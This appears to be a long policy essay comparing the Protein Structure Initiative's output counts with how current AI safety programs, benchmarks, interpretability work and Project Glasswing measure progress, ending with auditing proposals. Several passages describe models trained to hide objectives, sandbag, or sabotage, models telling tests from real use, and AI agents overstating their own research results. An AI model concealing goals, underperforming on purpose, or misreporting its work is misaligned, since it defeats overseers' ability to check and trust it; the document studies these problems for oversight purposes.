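The genome project and the consortium succeeded with very different counts. The genome project had a finite total, so its count showed what fraction of the work was done. A finite total also stops a program from choosing easy work forever, because eventually only the hard part remains. The PSI had no finite total, so its managers could report steady progress without knowing how much was left.

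Uniform units also help because if one unit is worth about as much as another, it doesn't matter which ones a producer chooses. Bases were not perfectly uniform, since some lie in important genes and others in repetitive DNA, but the project had promised to sequence all of them. Protein structures vary enormously in difficulty and value, and a producer who is free to choose will tend to pick the ones that are cheapest to solve, whether or not they are useful.

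A quality floor prevents a producer from increasing its count by making each unit worse. The genome project needed its floor, as the 2000 draft shows. The PSI's structures were as good as those from individual laboratories, but a quality floor doesn't ensure that a program chooses the right proteins.

Having known users partly makes up for outputs that vary and a list with no natural end. The consortium's proteins were no more uniform than the PSI's, and its list was finite only because people had agreed to stop adding to it. But somebody had asked for each protein, so a center that picked the easiest one would still produce something a sponsor wanted. Users can be wrong, though, and sponsors who pay for a list will neglect proteins that nobody has thought to ask about. For example, the structure that later helped explain the immune protein Zc3h12a would probably not have been on anybody's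 list.

Four programs are too few to show that these conditions are enough, or that a program needs all of them. The genome project also had more money, more public support and a simpler task than the others. But the comparison suggests that a program without a finite total or uniform units depends heavily on users who can say what they need.

### Gaming or a poor goal?

People game a measure when they raise it in ways that they know do nothing for the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. People can also pursue a poor goal honestly, by following the plan, reporting their work accurately and producing something of little use. These problems need different responses, because better auditing can help catch cheating but can't improve a bad plan.

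The PSI's record shows little sign of gaming. The structures were real and carefully determined. The closest the centers came to gaming was favouring proteins that were likely to crystallize. But they published their methods for doing so, and NIGMS's own 1998 planning workshop had recommended starting with the "easy ones".

The initiative's goal explains its results better than its output counts do. In the production phase, the plan assigned most of the large centers' effort to covering protein families, whether or not anyone was interested in them. If NIGMS had dropped every milestone in 2005 and kept that plan, the centers would probably still have solved mostly bacterial proteins that few biologists had asked for. If it had instead kept the milestones but counted only proteins that outside scientists had nominated, much as the consortium did, the total would have fallen and the structures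 would probably have been more useful.

The count still did some harm of its own, because it rewarded easy proteins and gave no credit for spending on modeling. It may also have made the goal harder to question. Even after the steering committee accepted John Moult's complaint about the drive for 3,000 structures, several members advised against large changes. When NIGMS redesigned the program in 2010, it changed the goal and the measures together, so the results of the last phase can't show which did more damage.

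## What do AI safety programs count today, and what do the counts leave out?

AI safety has no program as large or centralized as the Protein Structure Initiative, but several smaller ones now pay people to pursue goals that a funder has chosen. They usually describe the goal as an outcome, such as AI systems that reliably do what people intend, but report their results as totals of grants, papers or trained researchers. Most are only a few years old, so modest results so far would not show that they have failed.

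### What current programs promise and report

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on a program called Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the goal as letting fleets of AI agents produce software and control systems that are mathematically guaranteed to work correctly and fail safely.

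Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and a toolkit that makes the demonstrations possible. The deeper hope is that others will use the toolkit to build more important things after 2027. Ammann also hopes the demonstrations will change what engineers and regulators believe is achievable. Users can test a verified system against the one it replaces, but there is no obvious way to measure a change in what regulators believe.

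ARIA has already changed the program's goal. In its 2024 thesis, it aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". By 2026 AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and international agreement looked less likely, so the agency dropped that aim. It moved £18 million that it had planned to give to a single non-profit for machine learning work into tools, and cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA's speed is encouraging compared with NIGMS, which kept covering protein families for ten years. But a program that misses its original goal can still meet a revised one. ARIA still publishes the original thesis, so outsiders can at least judge the program against both goals.

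The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), funds research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 grants, £27 million in funding, and more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The application count shows that many researchers wanted to do the work. The figures could not include research results because AISI was only announcing the grants.

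The grant terms are a better guide to what AISI will count later. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asks for "clear, tangible outputs" and a plan for getting the findings to people who can use them. AISI pays each month after receiving reports on milestones, and at the end it checks whether the project met all its agreed outcomes. If the agreement lists papers and code, a project can pass that check without making any AI system safer. Grantees could likewise meet NIGMS's milestones without achieving the purpose of the funding.

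In its grant announcement, AISI promised another round for summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely that year.

MATS, which trains researchers in Berkeley and London, has a goal that is easier to count. MATS says it mainly wants to grow the fields of AI safety and security. For its summer 2026 intake, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. About half a year earlier, MATS had reported 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32. Citation totals almost never fall, and these would keep growing for a while if MATS closed tomorrow. Citations per paper hardly changed, from about 45 to 49. (The earlier announcement also counted more than 450 researchers, so MATS has probably changed whom it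 includes.)

The employment figures are closer to the goal. About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded safety startups. Some would have done so without MATS, and it isn't always clear what counts as safety work. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one of three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, makes the most direct claim about what MATS changed. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, Apollo may matter more than most of the 150 papers.

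Other groups set numerical targets for outcomes. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the non-profit safety laboratory promises "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. Whether it meets that target depends on what counts as a breakthrough, and FAR.AI has an obvious interest in defining the term broadly.

Focused research organizations have so far mostly worked outside AI safety. ARIA (2026) announced the first two that the incubator Convergent Research has launched in the UK, and neither works on AI safety. In an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, the head of Convergent listed fields from brain mapping to ocean carbon modeling. The closest to AI safety was software for mathematics, which is needed for work on proofs.

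Resolution, a new non-profit founded by researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, is closer in subject but has no end date and no single product. It wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its goal is to find principled reasons to expect a superintelligent system to behave well outside the tests, before anyone trains one. Resolution is pursuing many approaches at once and admits that all of them could fail. It also plans to speak up if it finds only obstacles. Its most useful result might be evidence that alignment is harder than companies assume, which a count of working methods would leave out.

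| Program | Main outputs | Outcome it hopes for | What the outputs leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguarded AI | Proof tools, verified systems | A more resilient society | Whether others adopt the tools |
| Alignment Project | Funded projects and their findings | Advanced AI that stays safe and under human control | Whether AI developers use the findings |
| MATS | Fellows, papers, citations | Less risk from unaligned AI | What the fellows would have done otherwise |
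| Resolution | Proofs, experiments | Justified confidence before superintelligence | Whether results for simplified cases apply to real systems |

### Benchmarks that rise on their own

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score how safely an AI model behaves. The score can rise because of safety work or because the model is more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with general capability.

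"Safetywashing" combined dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of test results that captures the most variation among the models, here about three quarters. The paper then correlated capability with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A company could therefore report progress on both benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

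Some tests did not fit the pattern. Scores on tests of social bias mostly didn't correlate with capability, and more capable models looked less safe on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. The correlation also depended on the scoring formula. Of two common scores for whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the one that also rewards accuracy correlated almost perfectly with capability, while the other correlated only weakly.

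A benchmark whose scores rise as models become more capable can still measure something people want, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods does less harm. But it is a poor measure of what a safety program achieved, because the scores would have risen without the program. The PSI had a similar problem with protein families whose structures other laboratories might have solved without it.

Later work has found other problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many reported improvements may therefore be noise. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model,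 Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. A good safety score can therefore describe little more than how a model behaves in tests.

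### Millions of features

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and for several years many of them relied on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognize.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (pieces of text), which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The researchers chose the total of 34 million before training and could have raised it by changing a setting, whereas a protein center had to solve another structure to raise its count.

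Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training data. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers built on these features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that is trained directly on the model's internal activity and needs much less compute. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

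One task could be unrepresentative, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a similar result on 113 datasets. The tests included conditions where features should help most, such as scarce or mislabeled data. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

The best reply is that these tests judge the method on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that an autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs someone to name the concept in advance. The PSI's defenders said something similar about proteins of unknown function. The point is fair, and it makes the value of the features harder to measure.

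Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) challenge that reply in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features did almost as well as fully trained ones on three standard tests. The artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model, but the poor recovery is a reason to doubt the method on real models, where the true features are unknown.

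DeepMind's team compared its output with an alternative that took fewer resources on a practical task, published the bad result and moved people to other work. The PSI's managers went years without doing this.

### Thousands of software flaws, a few hundred fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find security flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers fix it, so the output (flaws found) is unusually easy to distinguish from the outcome (flaws fixed).

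| Anthropic's records, November 2, 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The review totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The breakdown of the ledger comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), which reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state on September 8. In the eight weeks between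 the two, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates and 15 fixes, and duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had predicted the rise in duplicates because the longer a flaw remains unresolved, the more likely someone else is to find it.

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates but 4% of the 5,276 remaining ledger entries. The 4% figure is fairer because nobody could fix a flaw that Anthropic had not yet reported. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but argues that VulnCheck also misread Anthropic's figures.

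The ledger probably undercounted fixes as well. Garrity had found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, twice the number of fixes the ledger listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that confirmed patches had reached 629 by November 30, or 12% of the 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. The count rose by 412 in four weeks after rising by 15 in the previous eight, which looks more like late recording than a sudden increase in repairs.

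Companies that fix their own products don't appear in the ledger. Anthropic reports in its *Glasswing initial update* that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is describing its own project, but the fixes it mentions may well outnumber those in the ledger.

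Even with these corrections, most of the reported open-source flaws were still unresolved. The delay started at Anthropic, where people had checked only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 candidates, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company then offered maintainers a scanner of their own and sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked for all reports. This moved much of the checking to the maintainers.

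Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 such reports. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones, while 9 were still undecided. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings covers only the candidates that reviewers had checked, so it is weak evidence about unchecked reports like these. Curl is a single project, and the results may be better for others.

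The explanation for the PSI's poor returns that best fits Glasswing is that good results didn't reach their users. Extra reports can also do harm, unlike unneeded protein structures, because a maintainer who checks a mistaken report loses time that could have gone to fixing a real flaw.

### When papers and code become cheap

Glasswing has a backlog because AI multiplied one kind of work and left the checking to people. Ammann describes the same gap in programming, where AI agents can write more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, but checking has not sped up to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

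Before AI sped up the work, a count of papers or programs gave some indication of effort. Suppose a paper takes 300 hours to write and 6 hours to review carefully. A field that spends 30,000 hours a year on writing produces 100 papers, and its reviewers need 600 hours. If AI cuts the writing to 30 hours, the same researchers can produce 1,000 papers, and reviewing them properly takes 6,000 hours that nobody has set aside. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the time needed to write a paper falls faster than the time needed to review it.

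AI can also do the routine parts of research well and still get the science wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. The study covered three research problems, and newer models are better. But each failed attempt still produced code, experiments and a write-up, so a manager who counted those would have recorded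 it as a success.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter as a stopgap response to AI, and its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The limit applies to each submitter, so the total can keep growing as more people submit. These figures cover many sciences, and some of the extra papers are surely good, but a safety program whose paper count doubled between 2024 and 2026 only kept pace with arXiv as a whole.

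### The case for counting

Counts are easy to collect, and outsiders can check them. Anthropic could not easily have faked 217 fixes, because anyone can look up whether a program has a patch. Garrity could criticize Glasswing in such detail only because Anthropic had published the numbers, including unflattering ones. A funder that reported only its staff's opinion of the work would be much harder to hold to account. Counts also let a funder notice that a grantee has produced nothing, which experts can miss when the grantee is eloquent.

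A young field may also need a large volume of work. If nobody can tell in advance which approach to alignment will work, it makes sense to try many. If each of 60 projects has an independent 5% chance of a real advance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The MATS figures support a similar argument about people, since a field with few experienced researchers benefits from having more of them, even if most of their early papers are forgettable.

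But reviewers have to recognize the successes. With the same invented numbers, about 3 of the 60 projects succeed and 57 fail. If reviewers wrongly accept a tenth of the failures, they will count about 9 successes, of which only 3 are real. Ten times as many projects would produce 30 real advances and 57 false ones, so running more projects helps only as long as reviewers can keep up. Resolution, which plans to automate much of its research, says the key is knowing "the difference between apparent progress and real progress".

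### Where the comparison with protein structures breaks down

Anyone can check a protein structure against the X-ray data, and another laboratory can solve the same protein, so the PSI's critics only had to argue about whether its structures were useful, not whether they were right.

Some safety work is nearly as easy to check. People can test whether a patch closes a hole, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof. Even then, Ammann notes, we have to trust that people have correctly written the specification, the formal statement of what the system is supposed to do. The most important claims are much harder to check. Nobody can directly test whether a training method will keep a far more capable system honest until such a system exists. Resolution says that its own proofs will apply to simplified cases, and that even a formal proof will leave room for further tests. A safety program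 can therefore produce many results that are wrong as well as unneeded, and its count would not reveal this.

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The PSI offers no guidance on this problem because proteins don't respond to being studied.

In other ways the comparison is too harsh on safety programs. Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project have £86 million between them for several years of work, while the PSI spent around $70 million every year, so they displace less other research. The Alignment Project chose its 60 projects from researchers' own proposals, within priorities that AISI had set, which is closer to the grants Petsko preferred than to a production line. Its projects range from economics to the physics of training, so its managers would find it hard to run the program by a single number.

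AI safety results may also go out of date faster than protein structures. A structure from 2003 could still help train AlphaFold2 fifteen years later, which is the best argument for the PSI's patience. AISI warns that alignment methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow", and ARIA had to rewrite its plans within about two years. General theory could last longer than findings about one model. But Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, in which case a safety result that takes fifteen years to become useful would come too late.

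## How could a directed safety program measure progress better?

A safety program that can't wait fifteen years for its results to become useful has to find out early whether it is making progress. This is hard, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". But much of what went wrong at the PSI was visible within a few years, and fairly cheap checks would have shown NIGMS how little most biologists were using the structures. Other funders have tried most of these checks, though seldom in a way that shows how much the checks helped.

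### Start with a user and a decision

The guidelines for the PSI's pilot phase specifically did not require any relevance to biology, according to NIGMS's 2007 panel. One pilot center, which worked on tuberculosis proteins, had strong links to biology anyway. NIGMS did not include it in the production phase, but the panel thought the research community that had formed around it was still vibrant in 2007.

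A safety program can ask each team to write down, before it starts, who will use the result and what that person will do differently. For example, a team building a test for deception could write that the person who approves releases at a certain company will delay any model that fails it. A funder can then call that person and ask if this is true. Users should also be able to nominate work, as the sponsors of the Structural Genomics Consortium did and as biologists could in PSI:Biology.

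The best evidence for starting with a user comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a random sample of 10 DARPA programs to learn what had helped technologies reach users. Military or commercial demand was one of the two most important factors, and it was usually evident when a program began. The sample is small, however, and demand may partly be a sign that a technology was easier to finish. A commitment to pay is stronger evidence of demand than a letter of support. According to GAO, officials estimated that military users had committed future funding to 88 of the 175 projects that the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program funded in 2011.

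In AI safety, the obvious users are the companies whose models would be tested, and they may prefer tests their models pass. A program should therefore also take nominations from regulators and outside evaluators.

### Decide in advance when to stop

After concluding that nobody could finish the catalogue of protein families, the 2007 panel asked whether it might be worth solving the structures of all the proteins in a single organism, a goal that would at least have had an end. NIGMS could also have agreed beforehand to stop covering families when returns fell too low, for example once each new structure made it possible to model fewer than 100 more proteins. Returns fell below that level in PSI-2.

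DARPA's programs end by default, usually after three to five years, according to the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005). The agency may start another program in the same field, but it treats that as a new decision and ignores what it has already spent. Its program managers also leave after four or five years, and DARPA (2016) notes that their ID badges show their departure date.

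DARPA also stops some work early. Its ALASA program was developing a cheap rocket to launch small satellites into orbit from an aircraft at high altitude. Tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile, and commercial companies were already making launches cheaper, so DARPA ended work on the rocket in 2015. The second reason would also apply to a safety program whose benchmark scores would rise anyway as models became more capable.

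This is DARPA's own account, and a "new decision" can look just like an extension to outsiders. The greater risk is that a fixed end date stops good work just before it produces results, as Steven Almo thought had happened to the PSI. Someone should agree at the start to take over whatever is worth keeping.

### Have outsiders test what the outputs can do

PSI center directors held most of the seats on the steering committee that oversaw the program's measures of success. In December 2007 it had 14 center directors, three NIH staff and five scientists from outside the program, according to NIGMS. The directors' count of structures was accurate, but NIGMS also needed other people to test whether the structures let biologists do something new.

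Safety researchers have a promising test of this kind, called an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so scoring is easy. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in its training process, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams that examined the model found the hidden objective. A funder can learn much more from that result than from the number of published auditing methods.

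People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI auditors, which could start afresh each time. A single AI auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a way to search the training data were key to winning.

AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, while sparse autoencoders helped very little. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. A program that measured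 progress by the number of tools it produced would have counted all of these equally.

In AuditBench, the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so false alarms didn't lower its score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors five models. Two hid their abilities during tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

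*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The team trained three of five models to sabotage the company's work, and a researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and the researcher works for Anthropic and co-wrote the paper. The AI auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and averaging the results hid the clearest evidence. A program that reports only an average safety score could miss similar evidence.

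The main weakness of these games is that planted problems may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find than natural problems, because the training changed only a small part of the model, while Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check that a test model has kept its general abilities and still behaves naturally. It finds that earlier studies mostly reported only whether the planted behavior appeared, though Sheshadri and colleagues did check whether their models could still follow instructions.

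Audits can also look artificial, and a model that could tell an audit from real use might behave well only during the audit. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how well an AI auditor's conversations passed for real use. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with.

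### Report failures and give credit for difficulty

NIGMS (2007) required the PSI's production-phase centers to put their methods and interim results, including negative ones, in a public database called PepcDB. The panel found that the records were incomplete, particularly for proteins the centers had failed to solve, so a biologist couldn't easily learn what a center had already tried on a difficult protein.

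A rule with no penalty was evidently too weak. A funder could register each attempt before anyone knows the result and hold back the last payment until the team reports what happened. It also helps if failure doesn't ruin a career. DARPA's Mach 20 glider failed about nine minutes into both of its test flights, in 2010 and 2011, and the agency still named the project's manager Program Manager of the Year. In AI safety, Taylor and colleagues reported their auditors' defeat and released the models, so other researchers can try to do better.

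Counts should also reflect difficulty, or teams will choose easy work, as the PSI's centers did. A funder could set the weights using success rates like those in AuditBench, where the AI auditor, averaged across tools, succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If credit is inversely proportional to the usual success rate, finding a problem in the hardest type earns 2.3 times as much credit as finding one in the easiest. A team that finds five hard problems then scores 11.5, compared with 10 for a team that finds ten easy ones.

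The weights need revising as methods improve, and people will argue about them. The weights also reward difficult work whether or not it is useful. A PSI center could have scored well by solving very difficult protein structures that nobody wanted, so a funder should apply the weights only to work with a named user.

### Pay for distribution from the first day

NIGMS took six years to set up a repository for the PSI's cloned genes. The panel thought the repository should have opened at the start, and warned that it might struggle with the backlog.

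The delay also kept NIGMS from learning what people wanted. Two centers had received many requests for purified protein, and one of them had received few or no requests for clones. Yet the plan for the new repository covered only clones, and the panel couldn't tell whether it would handle proteins. If NIGMS had funded distribution from 2000, it would probably have noticed the demand for protein years earlier. A safety program could similarly pay an engineer to get its first test running inside a company before the team writes a second one, so that the team can use the company's complaints to improve later tests.

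This advice has less evidence behind it than the rest, and most of that evidence comes from the PSI's failure. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's counterpart to DARPA, has advisers who help teams bring their technology to market. It added this work to its quarterly project ratings in 2015, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). That shows a research agency can include such work in its ratings, but not that doing so helps more technologies reach users.

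Early distribution can also spread bad work. A popular safety test that misses serious problems may do more harm than one that nobody uses, because it falsely reassures people. The first users should be a few organizations that have agreed to report what goes wrong.

### Separate building tools from using them at scale

In November 2002, with more than two years of the pilot phase left, PSI center directors and their advisers discussed how its lessons could help design the production phase, according to NIGMS. By then, the pilot's results could improve the production plan but were unlikely to stop it. By 2005 the centers had staff and robots, which became an argument for continuing.

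In a go or no-go review, managers write down what first-stage result would justify a second stage before the first begins, and they commit money only to the first. People with nothing to gain from the second stage then decide whether the result is good enough.

DARPA is using staged reviews to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It considers a computer useful if it is worth more than it costs. That standard is much closer to an outcome than the number of qubits, the machine's basic units. Hopkins, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*, also said the key questions "aren't about who has the most qubits".

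| Stage | What companies do | Companies | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, six months | Describe a plausible design | 16, plus two from an earlier program | Up to $1 million each |
| B, one year | Write a detailed research plan | 11 by November 2025 | not given |
| C | Let independent experts test their hardware | Four more in October 2026 | Up to $300 million, according to one company |

DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) and *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describe the first two stages. IBM (2026), one of the four companies, describes the final tests, and the $300 million figure comes from *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies started at different times, so the drop from 18 to 11 doesn't mean DARPA rejected seven. But DARPA holds back most of the money until a company has passed two reviews, though nobody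 will know for years whether it chose well.

ARPA-E, which has a longer record, stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, and it added or removed milestones in at least 45% of the 440. Some of this flexibility is sensible, because about a third of the projects with the worst quarterly rating had a better one the next quarter. Stopping every project after one bad quarter would have ended some that recovered. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) also found in *Know when to fold 'em* that staff made changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Still, a team that can renegotiate every milestone faces little consequence for missing one. A safety program could let teams change their technical milestones but keep the condition for moving to large-scale production fixed.

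### Check a random sample for actual use

The PSI's defenders pointed to its best structures and its critics to the majority they considered useless, but neither had checked a random sample to see who was using them. NIGMS could have randomly selected 100 of the 2,700 structures that existed in 2007 and asked whether anyone outside the program had used each one, for what, and whether they could have managed without it. A sample of that size would estimate the share of structures used outside the program to within about 10 percentage points. If each check cost $1,000 in expert time, which is a guess, all 100 would have cost about as much as determining one structure.

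A safety program could do this one year after releasing its outputs to see who has tried them, and again after three years to see who still relies on them.

GAO examined 44 completed projects in the Rapid Innovation Program and found that half had reached a military program or another user. It couldn't give the same figure for the 150 programs that DARPA completed from 2010 to 2014, because DARPA was inconsistent about what counted as reaching users. GAO's sample of 10 DARPA programs was useful for finding causes but too small to measure a success rate. If half of all programs succeed, a random sample of 10 will quite often include only three successes or as many as seven.

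The checks also tend to stop when funding ends. GAO found that most of the defense programs meant to move technology into use didn't follow projects after handing them over, so nobody knew what benefits the projects had brought. The Defense Department also declined GAO's advice to make DARPA assess how projects would reach users at its regular reviews. A safety program should therefore set aside money at the start for the three-year check and have someone else hold it. Even a three-year check would miss some benefits, such as the PSI's contribution to AlphaFold2, which took much longer.

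### Keep a share for work nobody has asked for

NIGMS planned to put 60% to 70% of the production centers' effort into broad coverage of protein families, which was far too much given how few people wanted the structures. But a program that did only what users asked for would probably never have solved the structure that later helped explain the immune protein Zc3h12a. Reserving 10% to 20% of effort for work that users haven't requested seems reasonable for a safety program, though no study supports an exact figure.

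The program should spend the reserve on variety, since another structure from a well-covered protein family did very little to improve AlphaFold2. In safety research, this might mean testing kinds of behavior or kinds of models that no developer has asked about.

Two agencies already invite ideas they did not anticipate. ARPA-E chooses the subjects of most of its programs, but every three years it also accepts proposals on any subject within its mission. An official told the program Government Matters that the open call lets the agency discover areas "that we had no idea existed", Executive Gov reported. DARPA reopened the first stage of its quantum program in March 2026 and was particularly interested in distinct approaches, according to its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026).

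Managers can also use a reserve to hide weak projects, because nobody expects early results from it. The program should fix the reserve's size from the start so that they can't keep moving failing work into it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder gives a three-year program $30 million to build tests for dangerous model behavior, such as deceiving users or sabotaging code. The funder first plans to judge the program by the number of tests released, but then decides to use the number of planted problems the tests detect, false alarms they raise, and developer decisions they change. The numbers in this example are invented.

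| Spending, in millions | Judged by tests released | Judged by results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing tests | $25 | $9 |
| Shared tools | $2 | $4 |
| Planted problems and outside auditors | $1 | $8 |
| Engineers who work with developers | $2 | $5 |
| Behaviors nobody has asked about | $0 | $3 |
| Checks on use after one and three years | $0 | $1 |

Under the first plan, the program writes 250 tests at $100,000 each. Under the second, it writes 30 at $300,000 each, and each one has a named user.

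An outside team then trains 40 models, 20 with a planted problem and 20 harmless. Suppose each test wrongly flags a harmless model 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* tests flags a given harmless model is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% for 30 tests and 92% for 250.

| Result | 250 tests | 30 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted problems detected, out of 20 | 19 | 14 |
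| Harmless models flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Developer decisions changed for good reason | 1 | 6 |
| Cost per changed decision | $30 million | $5 million |

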